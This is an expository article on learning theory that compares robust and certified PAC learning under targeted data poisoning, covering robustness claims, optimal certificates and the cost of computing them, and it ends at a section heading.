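# Robust and certified PAC learning under data poisoning: when the two notions coincide and when robustness claims must be true

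## What do robust learning and certified learning mean?

Data poisoning means deliberately altering the examples a machine-learning algorithm learns from. Anyone who can post product reviews or report emails as spam can add false examples to a training set and so influence the trained system's predictions. In learning theory, a robust learner still predicts correctly on most inputs when an adversary alters a limited number of its training examples. A certified learner does the same and also gives, with each prediction, a claimed number of alterations that the prediction would withstand. This number is called a robustness claim or certificate.

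How much robust and certified learning differ depends on when a robustness claim must be true. A wrong prediction can rest on so much data that no small change to the data would alter it, so a robustness claim can be true even when the prediction is wrong. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) distinguished two requirements in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*. Under the conditional requirement, a claim must be true if the predicted label is correct but may be false otherwise. Under the unconditional requirement, every claim must be true. Stating either requirement exactly takes some of the theory of learning from clean data.

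### Learning from clean examples

A learner is an algorithm that takes a list of examples, each an input with its label, and outputs a predictor, a function from inputs to labels. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, introduced by Leslie Valiant in 1984, sets a standard for learners. Training and test examples come from the same unknown probability distribution. Given enough independent training examples, the learner must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a predictor with error at most ε. The δ allows for an unlucky sample and the ε for small mistakes. Error, or risk, is the probability of a wrong label on a fresh example. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, writes it as the average of the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

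Suppose a seed germinates exactly when the temperature is between 10 and 30 degrees. The learner does not know these limits and sees only the results of trials at random temperatures. A simple method outputs the smallest range that contains every successful trial. That range always lies inside the true one, so mistakes occur only in the gaps at the two ends. For the error to exceed ε, a strip of probability ε/2 at one end of the true range must contain no trials, which has probability at most 2(1 − ε/2)^m after m trials. With ε = 0.1, 72 trials bring that probability below 0.05.

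The seed problem is realizable, meaning that some predictor in the class under study makes no errors on clean data. Here the class is all temperature ranges. If some seeds failed at 20 degrees by bad luck, no range would be perfect, and the learner could only try to come within ε of the best one. *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)* (Dughmi, 2025) calls this more general case the agnostic setting. Gao and colleagues define learnability for the realizable setting. They assume realizability only for the clean data, so poisoned data need not fit any predictor in the class.

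The number of examples needed to learn a class depends on its VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Temperature ranges have VC dimension 2. They can give two temperatures all four combinations of labels, but they cannot give three temperatures every combination, because no single range contains the lowest and the highest but leaves out the middle one. Boxes with sides parallel to the axes extend ranges to n measurements, and Dughmi gives their VC dimension as 2n. Blumer and colleagues showed in 1989 that every class of finite VC dimension is PAC learnable, as *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) recounts.

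A proper learner always outputs a predictor from the given class, while an improper learner may output any function. Suppose three proper learners return the ranges 0–3, 2–8 and 7–10, and a fourth algorithm predicts by majority vote among them. It predicts germination only from 2 to 3 and from 7 to 8. No single range does that, so the voting algorithm is improper. Improper learning can help even without an adversary. Proper learners in general need more examples, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, and Steve Hanneke proved in 2016 that improper learners can avoid this factor.

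Meeting the PAC standard does not protect this learner against false data. If an adversary replaces one of the 72 trials with a false report of germination at 45 degrees, the smallest range containing every success now includes 45 degrees, and the learner wrongly predicts germination there. An adversary who knows the test temperature can cause the same error at any temperature outside the true range with a single false example, however many honest trials there are.

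### Poisoning aimed at one input

In instance-targeted poisoning, the adversary knows in advance which test input the learner will face. A loan applicant who can tamper with a bank's records cares about one decision only, an example that Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, use. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, describe the attack as a game, which runs as follows once the distribution is fixed:

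1. The distribution produces a clean training set S of m examples.
2. The same distribution produces a target, an input x with its correct label y. The adversary sees S, x and y.
3. The adversary alters up to b examples of S, which gives a poisoned set S′. The number b is the budget, and η = b/m is the poisoning rate.
4. The learner trains on S′ without knowing the target or which examples are false.
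5. The resulting predictor labels x. The adversary wins if that label is not y.

The adversary can choose a different attack for each target input. It may therefore be able to cause an error on any input it chooses, even if it cannot make the learner output a single predictor that errs on all of them.

Attack classes differ in what they count as an alteration. A second learner for the seed problem illustrates the differences. It predicts the outcome at a given temperature by majority vote among all trials within one degree, with ties going to germination. Suppose the training set contains exactly nine trials between 28.6 and 31.4 degrees. Seven of them lie between 29.4 and 30 degrees, where the seed germinated, and two lie between 30 and 30.6 degrees, where it did not. At 29.6 degrees, the learner uses all nine trials and correctly predicts germination by seven votes to two. The table lists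 the smallest budget that reverses this prediction for each attack class of Gao and colleagues.

| Attack class | What a budget of b allows | Budget needed at 29.6 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing | exchange up to b examples for arbitrary ones | 3 |
| Label flipping | change the labels of up to b examples | 3 |
| Adding | insert up to b arbitrary examples | 6 |
| Removing | delete up to b examples | 6 |
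| Adding or removing | delete up to b examples, then insert up to b | 3 |

A flipped label moves a vote from one side to the other, so three flips turn a seven-to-two vote into four-to-five. Adding or removing a trial changes the margin by only one vote. In all five classes the adversary may also reorder the examples, which doesn't affect a learner that only counts votes.

Replacement is the main case below. Flipping a label is one kind of replacement, so a prediction that survives b replacements also survives b label flips. An impossibility proof is stronger if the attacker only flips labels, because an attacker who can replace examples can then defeat every learner too. There are also practical reasons to study weaker attackers. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) lets the attacker only add examples, because online systems constantly take in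 new data, while changing old records would require breaking into the system.

When a learner makes random choices, Gao and colleagues by default let the adversary know those choices before it alters the data. Chornomaz and colleagues call this public randomness. With private randomness, the adversary must alter the data before the learner draws its random bits. Gao and colleagues call an adversary in this position "weak". This term is unrelated to their "weaker requirement" on claims, which is the conditional one.

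### From certified error rates to certified predictions

The first certificates against poisoning concerned a predictor's overall performance. Steinhardt and colleagues studied defenders who delete outliers and then fit a model to the remaining data. They computed an approximate upper bound on the test loss that any attack could cause. For an idealized defender who knows the true centre of each class, they certified an error of at most 7% in telling handwritten 1s from 7s, even with 30% poisoned data added. The bound assumes that training and test error stay close and that deleting outliers does little harm to the clean data.

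A bound of 7% on the whole population doesn't show which inputs make up the 7%, and a targeted attacker needs only one. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, therefore guaranteed individual predictions. With each prediction, their classifier returns a number of training labels that an adversary could flip without changing that prediction. They describe this as the first such pointwise defence against any kind of data poisoning. On a benchmark of dog and fish images, it kept 81.3% certified accuracy against an adversary that could reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to below 1%. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, extended pointwise certificates to inserted and deleted examples. They could certify the prediction against more than 500 insertions for at least half of the test images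 in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

A pointwise method computes its certificate after training, from the trained models' behavior on the input in question, and does not guarantee in advance that the certificate will be large. Gao and colleagues criticized the earlier work for lacking this guarantee and asked when a learner can provably give correct, certified predictions on most inputs. To pose that question, they had to define risk, robustness and certification for learners in general.

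### Risk and robustness

Write L(S)(x) for the label that learner L gives to input x after training on S, with any random choices held fixed. Targeted risk at budget b is the probability that a random test example has an attack within the budget that produces a wrong label:

Risk(S, b) = Pr( L(S′)(x) ≠ y for some S′ within budget b of S ).

The probability is over the test example (x, y), while S stays fixed. The robustness of one example is the smallest budget that suffices for a wrong label:

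Rob(S, x, y) = the smallest b such that L(S′)(x) ≠ y for some S′ within budget b of S.

If no budget suffices, robustness is infinite. Both quantities describe the learner rather than a trained predictor, because the learner trains again after each attack and usually produces a different predictor.

For 0–1 loss the two definitions carry the same information. A larger budget permits every attack that a smaller one permits. Robustness is therefore at most b exactly when some attack within budget b produces a wrong label, which is the event that targeted risk measures. Hence

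Risk(S, b) = Pr( Rob(S, x, y) ≤ b ).

Suppose a population consists of five equally likely test examples with robustness 0, 1, 3, 3 and 8. Targeted risk is 20% at budget 0, where it equals the ordinary error. It rises to 40% at budgets 1 and 2, 80% at budgets 3 to 7, and 100% from budget 8 on. Gao and colleagues show that average robustness can also be computed from these risks, as the sum of 1 − Risk(S, b) over all budgets b = 0, 1, 2 and so on. In the example this sum is 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 5 × 0.2 = 3, which is the mean of the five robustness values.

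Both definitions use the true label y, so if the learner already mislabels x after training on clean data, the adversary doesn't need to change any data and robustness is zero. For the voting learner at 30.4 degrees, the nine trials within one degree are the same as at 29.6 degrees, and it again predicts germination by seven to two. The prediction is wrong because the true limit is 30 degrees. Robustness is therefore 3 at 29.6 degrees and 0 at 30.4 degrees, although the votes are identical and three replacements would reverse either prediction.

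Both predictions are stable, meaning that neither label changes under any alteration of up to two examples. Stability does not depend on the true label, and Hanneke and colleagues point out that a learner which always outputs 0 is perfectly stable and useless. They also relate targeted risk to the instability at budget b, which is the probability that a prediction is unstable. Targeted risk is at least the larger of the ordinary error and the instability, and at most their sum. The upper limit holds because every input that counts towards targeted risk either has a wrong label already or has a correct one that an attack can change. Targeted risk is at least as large as the instability because a label that can change takes at least two values within the budget, and at least one of them must be wrong.

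### What a claim refers to

A certifying predictor returns a pair for each input x: a label y′ and a whole number k, the robustness claim. Because the true label y is unavailable to the learner, Gao and colleagues check the claim against the predicted label. They replace y with y′ in the definition of robustness and compare Rob(S, x, y′) with k. At 30.4 degrees, the voting learner's robustness is 0 against the true label but 3 against its own prediction, so a claim that the prediction survives two replacements would be true.

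A robustness claim can therefore be true even when the prediction is wrong. It then rules out tampering, up to a stated amount, as the cause of the mistake. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, describes the guarantee as "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways". This guarantee has some value to a person whose loan or parole depends on the decision, but it is not evidence that the decision was right.

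In Gao and colleagues' definition, the formula and the wording differ by one alteration. Under the formula, a claim of k is true if Rob(S, x, y′) is at least k, but they describe the claim as a promise that the label does not change under an attack with budget k. Robustness is the smallest budget that does change the label, so the label is guaranteed to survive only k − 1 alterations. At 29.6 degrees, a claim of 3 is true under the formula, even though three replacements reverse the prediction. For Hanneke and colleagues, by contrast, the optimal certificate, the largest true claim a learner could make, corresponds to the largest number of replacements that never changes the label.

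Throughout, a claim of k is true when the predicted label stays the same under every alteration of up to k examples, that is, when Rob(S, x, y′) > k. Under this definition, the voting learner's optimal certificate is 2 at both temperatures. A difference of one in k does not affect how fast a tolerable budget can grow with m, but it matters when a claim at budget b has to match targeted risk at the same b.

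Certified correctness at budget b is the probability that the learner predicts correctly and makes a claim of at least b. If the voting learner claims 2 at both temperatures, its prediction at 29.6 degrees counts towards certified correctness at budget 2, but its prediction at 30.4 degrees does not because it is wrong. Neither prediction counts at budget 3. Experimental papers measure the same quantity on a finite test set and call it certified accuracy.

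### Two requirements on claims

For a training set S, let the learner return label y′ and claim k on input x, whose true label is y. The two requirements are:

- Conditional: if y′ = y, the label must survive every alteration of up to k examples. If y′ ≠ y, any k is acceptable.
- Unconditional: the label must survive every alteration of up to k examples, whether or not y′ = y.

The seed example shows where they part. Suppose the voting learner claimed 50 at both temperatures instead of 2.

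| | 29.6 degrees (correct) | 30.4 degrees (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness against the true label | 3 | 0 |
| Replacements the predicted label survives | 2 | 2 |
| Claim of 2 | meets both requirements | meets both requirements |
| Claim of 50 | breaks both requirements | breaks only the unconditional one |

A user who sees the prediction for 30.4 degrees with a claim of 50 cannot tell that the conditional requirement no longer applies, because they do not know the true label either.

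The budget b may depend on the number m of training examples. A class is robustly PAC learnable at budget b if there is a learner such that, for every ε and δ, some m is large enough that, for every realizable distribution, the targeted risk at budget b is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The probability is over the clean training set and the learner's random choices. Certified PAC learnability replaces the condition on targeted risk with the requirement that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the learner's claims meet the chosen requirement and certified correctness at budget b is at least 1 − ε. A universal certifying learner makes true claims for every possible training set, including unlikely ones.

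The condition on certified correctness keeps certification from being trivial. A learner that claims 0 for every prediction never makes a false claim, but it has no certified correctness at any budget above 0. At the other extreme, a learner could claim b everywhere without any guarantee that the claims are true. Gao and colleagues' definition requires claims to be true unconditionally. They mention the conditional requirement only in a remark, noting that it would make robust and certified PAC learning equivalent.

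## If claims need be true only for correct predictions, do the two notions coincide?

Gao and colleagues argue in one sentence, in Remark 2.4 of the full version of their paper, that the two notions are equivalent under the conditional requirement. If a class is robustly PAC learnable at budget b, they write, a learner can "simply output b as its certifying guarantee" with every prediction. The equivalence holds, but the argument has a gap, because some of these constant claims can be false even when the predicted label is correct.

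### The two directions of the proof

A certified learner is always robust. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, its claims meet the conditional requirement and its certified correctness at budget b is at least 1 − ε. Any test input that counts towards certified correctness has a correct label and a claim of at least b. Because the label is correct, the conditional requirement ensures that the claim is true, so the adversary cannot cause an error there by altering up to b examples. Targeted risk at budget b is therefore at most ε, with the same m, ε and δ. This half of the proof uses only claims attached to correct labels, so the conditional requirement is sufficient.

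For the other direction, we start with a robust learner whose targeted risk at budget b is at most ε, and attach the claim b to every prediction. Targeted risk includes ordinary errors, so at least a 1 − ε fraction of the labels are correct. Each of these carries a claim of b, so certified correctness is at least 1 − ε. We still have to show that the claim is true for every correct label, as the definition requires, because low targeted risk guarantees this only for most inputs.

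### Four kinds of test input

A prediction is fragile if some alteration within the budget changes its label, and stable otherwise. Each prediction is also right or wrong, which gives four groups. Suppose 10,000 equally likely test inputs are divided as follows.

| Group | Inputs | Claim of b | Conditional requirement | Unconditional requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and stable | 9,500 | true | met | met |
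| Right and fragile | 300 | false | broken | broken |
| Wrong and stable | 150 | true | met | met |
| Wrong and fragile | 50 | false | met | broken |

Every input outside the first group counts towards targeted risk, which is therefore 500 in 10,000, or 5%. The constant claim is false on 350 inputs, and on 300 of these the label is correct. Read literally, the conditional requirement fails, and it would fail even if only one input were correctly labelled but fragile. The gap and the two repairs described below are derived from Gao and colleagues' definitions but do not appear in their paper.

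From the groups we can also calculate the exact targeted risk, which Hanneke and colleagues only bound. Here the ordinary error is 2% and the instability is 3.5%, so their result places the targeted risk between 3.5% and 5.5%. The upper bound adds the two rates, which counts twice the 50 inputs that are both wrong and fragile. Subtracting their 0.5% share once gives 5%.

Choosing a smaller ε does not close the gap in general. With these 10,000 inputs, a targeted risk below 1 in 10,000 would have to be zero, so the constant claim would be true everywhere. But a PAC learner must succeed on every distribution with a number of examples that depends only on ε and δ, and some distributions spread their probability over far more inputs.

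Predictions that are stable but wrong are common in practice, at least for attacks on test inputs. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports results for randomized smoothing, which labels an image by a majority vote over many noisy copies of it. On ImageNet photographs, the method certified 70.06% of predictions as stable under small changes to the image, but only 56.08% of predictions were both certified and correct, so about one in five certified predictions was wrong.

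### Repair by tolerating some false claims

One repair is to weaken the requirement so that it limits false claims only where the predicted label is correct. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, at most a share ε of test inputs may receive a correct label with a false claim, and certified correctness must still be at least 1 − ε. The constant claim now meets the requirement, because inputs that are correctly labeled but fragile count toward targeted risk and so make up at most a share ε of test inputs.

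The converse holds with an extra factor of two. At least 1 − ε of the inputs have a correct label with a claim of b or more, and at most ε have a correct label with a false claim. Removing the second group from the first leaves at least 1 − 2ε of the inputs with a correct label that survives b alterations, so targeted risk is at most 2ε. The factor does not affect which classes are learnable, since a learner can aim for ε/2 instead. In the example, the constant claim has a certified correctness of 98%, and 3% of inputs have a correct label with a false claim. The 2% shortfall in certified correctness and this 3% add up to the targeted risk of 5%.

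The limit on false claims is essential because certified correctness alone does not prevent exaggerated claims. Suppose the smallest-range learner for the seed problem claimed 1 for every prediction after 72 trials. With probability above 95%, its certified correctness at budget 1 would be at least 90%. But every claim outside the true range would be false, because a single false report could change the prediction there. If half the test temperatures lay outside that range, half the claims would be false.

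Under this repair, the choice between the two requirements no longer affects learnability. The constant claim is false exactly on the fragile inputs, whether or not the prediction is correct, and the share of such inputs (3.5% in the example) is at most the targeted risk. A robust learner with constant claims therefore also meets an unconditional version of the relaxed requirement, in which all false claims count towards the permitted share.

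Zargarbashi and colleagues make a similar trade-off for attacks on test images. In their experiments, randomized smoothing needs 1,950 runs of the classifier to certify one image. They replace these runs with a test that needs only one, but it may approve some predictions that an attack can change. They tune the test to keep the average share of inputs with these false approvals within a chosen limit. With the limit set at 5%, they measured 2.29%. A false approval counts whether or not the original label was correct, so their guarantee corresponds to the unconditional version. Unlike a constant claim, which approves every prediction, their test rejects many images.

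### Repair by computing each claim

The other repair keeps the conditional requirement and changes the claim. The learner claims b if no alteration within the budget changes the label, and 0 otherwise. In the example, it claims b for 9,650 inputs and 0 for the other 350, and all the claims are true. Certified correctness is 95%, which equals one minus the targeted risk, so the learner needs no extra examples and no larger ε or δ.

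This repair establishes the equivalence in Gao and colleagues' remark without loosening the definition. However, checking stability directly could require retraining on every possible altered training set. The optimal certificate takes as much computation and gives the exact number of alterations each label can withstand. Because the computed claims are also true for wrong labels, the repair meets the unconditional requirement too, although the remark requires only the conditional one.

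### What a constant claim gives a user

A user who sees b beside all 10,000 predictions is seeing the same guarantee about the learner each time. In the example, the guarantee is that the learner labels at least 95% of inputs correctly under any attack within the budget. A bank that processes all 10,000 applications can use this figure to bound its expected losses. But the 300 applicants whose decisions are correct but fragile see the same b as the 9,500 whose decisions are correct and secure.

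The constant claim also doesn't help a user judge whether a label is correct, because the chance of a correct label is still 98% after the user reads the claim. Claims computed for each input give some information. In the example, about 98.4% of the labels with a claim of b are correct, compared with about 86% of those with a claim of 0. These percentages depend on how the groups are divided, and another learner could make more of its mistakes on stable inputs.

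The constant claim also stays the same when the training sample is unlucky, because the learner chooses b from the number of examples alone. PAC learning allows a probability of up to δ that targeted risk exceeds ε, perhaps by a wide margin, and the learner would still claim b for every prediction. A computed claim would drop to 0 wherever the unlucky sample had made a label fragile.

The same difficulty arises in conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers that contains the true one at a stated rate. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) point out in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that this rate is an average over a population, while many users want a guarantee for a given individual. Exact guarantees of that kind are impossible without assumptions about the distribution. Claims about stability avoid this obstacle because whether a label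 stays the same after b alterations depends only on the learner, its training set and the input. A long enough computation can therefore, in principle, determine this for one individual.

### Does a learner know which labels are correct?

Gao and colleagues prefer the unconditional requirement because a learner usually cannot be fully confident that a prediction is correct. For this reason, they write, known methods already make claims that are true whether or not the prediction is correct. Test scores alone cannot confirm that a method does this, because certified accuracy excludes claims attached to incorrect predictions. The evidence has to come from the proof behind the method's claims.

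How often a learner can be certain of a label depends on the class and the distribution. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied learners that may decline to answer but must never answer wrongly, assuming clean, realizable data. The best such learner answers only where all predictors in the class that fit the training examples agree. The true function is one of these predictors, so the agreed label must be correct. For a finite class of size |F| and m training examples, the share of inputs this learner declines is at most of the order of (|F| + ln(1/δ))/m, with probability at least 1 − δ, and this bound approaches zero as m grows. For linear classifiers, however, El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a distribution on which any learner that never errs must decline every input.

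Both situations can arise in the seed problem. If seeds germinated at 12 and 28 degrees and failed at 8 and 31, every range that fits these trials gives the same answer except between 8 and 12 degrees and between 28 and 31. But if the true range is so narrow that no trial fell inside it, any untested temperature might belong to it. The learner then can't be certain about any untested temperature, even though predicting failure everywhere would almost always be right.

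According to *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023), the star number of a class determines how often a never-wrong learner must decline in the worst case. The star number is the size of the largest set of inputs for which some predictor in the class has, for each input, a rival in the class that disagrees with it on that input and no other in the set. For temperature ranges the star number is infinite, because however many temperatures are chosen, a very narrow range can contain any one of them and leave out the rest.

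The premise that learners rarely know which labels are correct is therefore too broad, at least for clean data. A better argument for preferring true claims does not depend on how often a learner is certain. Suppose that two functions in the class both fit the training set but disagree on an input x. The learner cannot tell which of them is true, so it returns the same label and claim in either case. The label is correct under one of the two functions, and the claim must then be true to meet the conditional requirement. Stability does not depend on the true label, so the claim is also true if the other function is the right one. If the learner is instead certain that its label is correct, the conditional requirement applies directly.

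A learner can thus take advantage of the conditional requirement only where the training data rule out its own label. For example, if one of the failures near 30.4 degrees happened at 30.2, no range that fits the trials contains 30.4, but the voting learner still predicts germination there. The conditional requirement would permit an exaggerated claim of 50 at that point. But a learner that could work out that this claim is permitted would also know that its label is wrong, and could report the other label instead.

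This argument assumes that the requirement holds for every training set and every true function that fits it. The PAC definition allows violations with probability δ, so some claims can be false on unlikely samples. Poisoning also removes much of the certainty that El-Yaniv and Wiener describe. After one false report of germination at 45 degrees, all the ranges that fit the trials may give the same wrong label, or no range may fit them.

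## If every claim must be true, is certified learning harder than robust learning?

Certified learning needs no more data than robust learning, even if every claim must be true for every possible training set. Any robust learner can attach a true claim to each prediction without changing its labels. However, computing the right number to claim can take far longer than training the learner.

### A certificate that ignores the true label

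Hanneke and colleagues define the optimal certificate for deterministic learners. Writing out the random seed r extends the definition to randomized ones:

k*(S, r, x) = the largest k such that L_r(S′)(x) = L_r(S)(x) for every S′ that differs from S in at most k examples.

The formula depends only on the learner, its seed, the training set and the input, not on the true label y. A learner can therefore compute the optimal certificate for its own prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct.

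The optimal certificate is easy to calculate for some learners. In the seed problem, for example, one learner outputs the smallest range containing every successful trial. If 40 trials succeeded, 12 of them below 15 degrees and 28 above, this learner predicts germination at 15 degrees. To reverse that prediction, an adversary must replace all the successes on one side of 15, which takes at least 12 replacements, so the optimal certificate is 11. At any temperature outside the learned range, the optimal certificate is 0, because one false success there would reverse the prediction. Neither calculation uses the true limits of 10 and 30 degrees.

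### From a robust learner to a certified one

Hanneke and colleagues note that a learner can always output optimal certificates if computation is not a concern. Together with the definitions of Gao and colleagues, this makes robust and certified learnability equivalent under the unconditional requirement. The derivation below is an inference from the two papers and generalizes the earlier computed claims of b or 0.

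1. Start with a learner L that is robust at budget b. For suitable m, its targeted risk is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set and the seed.
2. Build a second learner that trains exactly as L does and returns the same label for every input, together with the claim k*(S, r, x).
3. Every such claim is true by the definition of k*. This holds for all training sets, seeds and inputs, so the second learner is a universal certifying learner.
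4. Take a test example (x, y) that no attack within the budget can turn into an error. Leaving the data alone is one of the adversary's options, so the label on S is correct. Every altered training set gives the same correct label, so k* is at least b. The example therefore counts towards certified correctness.

The converse of step 4 also holds. If the learner labels a point correctly with a true claim of at least b, no attack within budget b can cause an error at that point. Certified correctness at budget b therefore equals one minus targeted risk at budget b, for every training set and seed. The new learner meets the certified standard with the same m, ε and δ as L.

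The predictor does not change either, so a proper learner remains proper. For example, the smallest-range learner is proper and can make optimal claims by counting, but it is still a poor certified learner. Its claims are 0 outside the true range, so if half of all test temperatures lie there, its certified correctness at budget 1 is at most one half. For the same reason, its targeted risk at that budget is at least one half.

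Proper learners that are also robust exist for some important classes. Hanneke and colleagues construct one for linear classifiers, which divide the inputs with a line, plane or hyperplane. Their learner trains many linear classifiers on separate parts of the data and looks for one linear classifier that agrees with their majority wherever that majority is large enough. How large it must be depends on the projection number of the class, which is finite for linear classifiers. The learner is deterministic, so the derivation above turns it into a proper learner whose claims are always true.

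This helps to explain a contrast in Gao and colleagues' results. Their general certified learner, which takes a majority vote, is improper, while a simpler robust learner of theirs can be proper but has no certificate. A proper learner that is robust against an adversary who knows its seed can add true claims without any loss and stay proper, so the difficulty is in finding such a learner rather than in certifying it.

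### How often the claims are large

The claims of a robust learner are also large on most inputs. A prediction is unstable at budget b exactly when its optimal certificate is below b. The bounds on targeted risk given earlier, Observation 2.4 of Hanneke and colleagues, are therefore also a statement about claims:

max(ordinary error, Pr(k* < b)) ≤ targeted risk ≤ ordinary error + Pr(k* < b).

If targeted risk is at most 5%, at most 5% of predictions can have an optimal certificate below b. Earlier pointwise methods lacked this kind of advance guarantee.

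The two terms on the right require different data. Estimating ordinary error requires labelled test examples, but unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate how often k* falls below b, because k* does not depend on y. A hospital with many patient records but few confirmed diagnoses could therefore measure its classifier's instability much more precisely than its error, provided it could compute the certificates.

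### The cost of searching through every attack

The direct way to check a claim of b is to retrain on every training set the adversary could produce. There are C(m, b) ways to choose b of the m examples, and each chosen example can become any of |X||Y| possible examples, where |X| is the number of inputs and |Y| the number of labels. The search therefore takes about

C(m, b) · (|X||Y|)^b

rounds of training. The table gives this number for 100 training examples when only 20 different examples are possible, such as ten temperatures with two outcomes each. For comparison, it also gives the number of ways to flip exactly b labels.

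| Budget b | Ways to flip b labels | Ways to replace b examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 4,950 | 1.98 million |
| 3 | 161,700 | 1.29 billion |
| 5 | 75.3 million | 241 trillion |

These numbers apply only if the examples keep their positions. If the learner is sensitive to order and the adversary may also reorder the data, the search has to cover up to 100! (about 10^158) orderings of each set.

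With real-valued inputs, there are infinitely many possible replacements, and Hanneke and colleagues warn that the optimal certificate "can be impossible to compute" by trying them all. An exact answer is sometimes still possible with an infinite domain. For example, temperatures are real numbers, but counting successes gives the exact certificate of the smallest-range learner.

A proof can sometimes replace training on every possible poisoned dataset. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (2019) describes Antidote, a tool that tries to prove that no attack of a given size changes a decision tree's label for an input. On a dataset of handwritten 1s and 7s, one such proof covered about 10^432 possible training sets.

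### Can a clever algorithm always avoid the search?

For some learners, certified learning is probably no harder than robust learning. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied an adversary who flips labels and knows only that the victim uses a linear classifier. They asked how many labels must change before some linear classifier fits all the altered data and gives the test input the adversary's chosen label. In one dataset with thousands of training examples, changing two labels was enough for a linear classifier to label a handwritten 0 as a 4.

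Gupta and colleagues prove that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves such problems in time polynomial in the size of the data, and none exists unless P = NP. The proof starts from the vertex cover problem, which is to find the smallest set of points in a network that includes at least one end of every link. They create a training example labelled −1 for each point and one labelled +1 for each link. They choose the test input so that it can receive the label −1 only if, for every link, the adversary flips the label of the link or of one of its ends. Flipping a link is never better than flipping one of its ends, so the minimum number of flips equals the size of the smallest cover.

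The construction works for linear classifiers without a constant term, but it needs a small correction because the paper's definition allows one. The examples for points and the test input each have a single coordinate equal to 1, while the examples for links have three. The rule "positive if at least two coordinates are 1" is linear with a constant term. It fits all the training data and already labels the test input −1, so the adversary doesn't need to flip any labels. For a network with n points, adding n + 1 copies of the all-zero input with the label +1 repairs the proof. These copies rule out a negative constant term unless the adversary flips all of them, which takes more flips than covering every link.

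Gupta and colleagues' number is defined for a whole class of classifiers, while the optimal certificate is defined for one learner. Their result still implies that exact certificates can be hard to compute for a learner that is fast to run. Suppose a learner answers −1 if any linear classifier that fits the training data gives −1, and otherwise answers +1. Linear programming, an efficient method for solving systems of linear inequalities, can evaluate this rule. When the answer is +1, the fewest flips that change it are exactly Gupta and colleagues' number, which is hard to compute. This learner would generalize badly on many distributions, so the example doesn't show how hard exact certification is for good learners.

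However, a claim can be true without giving the exact number, because any lower bound on the optimal certificate is also true. Gupta and colleagues obtain a lower bound on their own measure by splitting the training data into small parts, solving each part exactly and adding up the results. The sum is never too high, because a classifier that fits the whole altered dataset also fits every part. A learner can also be designed so that a useful lower bound is easy to compute, for example by having many predictors vote and counting the votes. A loose bound reduces certified correctness, since some stable predictions then carry claims below b.

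### Exact certificates in special cases

Recent work has found exact certificates for some kinds of neural network, mostly against label flips. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first such method, LabelCert. It relies on the fact that an infinitely wide network trained with a certain loss behaves like a support vector machine, a classifier that weighs each training label by its importance and by how similar its input is to the test input. The network's architecture determines this similarity measure, called the neural tangent kernel.

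Flipping labels also changes the importance weights that training gives them. Sabanayagam and colleagues describe the optimal weights by a set of equations and inequalities, which lets them combine attack and training into a single optimization problem with some yes-or-no variables. Solving it gives the worst result any attack within the budget could produce. Problems of this type are NP-hard in general, and LabelCert is practical only for a few hundred labelled examples.

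Strong regularization, which limits the influence of any single example, makes the problem much easier. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) prove that such regularization makes all the importance weights equal, whatever the labels. With two classes, the prediction is then a vote in which each training label is weighted by its example's similarity to the test input.

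The best attack flips the labels that support the prediction most. Suppose five labels contribute 3, 2, 2, 1 and −1 to the current prediction, for a total of 7. Flipping the first changes its contribution from 3 to −3 and lowers the total to 1. Flipping one of the 2s then lowers the total to −3, which changes the prediction. No single flip can change it, so the optimal certificate under label flipping is 1.

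Small changes to the question can make it harder or easier to answer. With more than two classes, finding the fewest label flips that produce one particular prediction is NP-hard, even for these simplified networks. The optimal certificate needs only the fewest flips that change the prediction to any other class, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues show that finding this number takes polynomial time. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their method certified some correct predictions against up to 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training data.

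These certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. A real network's output differs from the idealized model's, and although the difference shrinks as the network gets wider, it can matter when a vote is close. A claim that is optimal for the idealized model could then be false for the real network, which would violate the unconditional requirement that claims be true. Strong regularization can also reduce accuracy on clean data, although Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that accuracy remained competitive.

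Another approach avoids the idealized model by putting every step of training into the optimization problem. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) represents the altered data, each parameter update and the final test in one problem. The method covers label flips and the replacement of examples with arbitrary ones from a bounded domain. The objective counts errors on a test set, but the same equations would give an optimal certificate if the test set were a single input and the predicted label replaced the true one.

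This generality limits Sosnin and colleagues' method to very small problems. All the experiments use models with a single linear layer. With 100 synthetic training examples and a one-hour limit, the solver could prove its answer optimal only for fewer than six label flips. If it stops early, the solver still returns a valid bound on the damage, so a learner using the method could make a weaker but true claim.

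### What a claim means when the seed is secret

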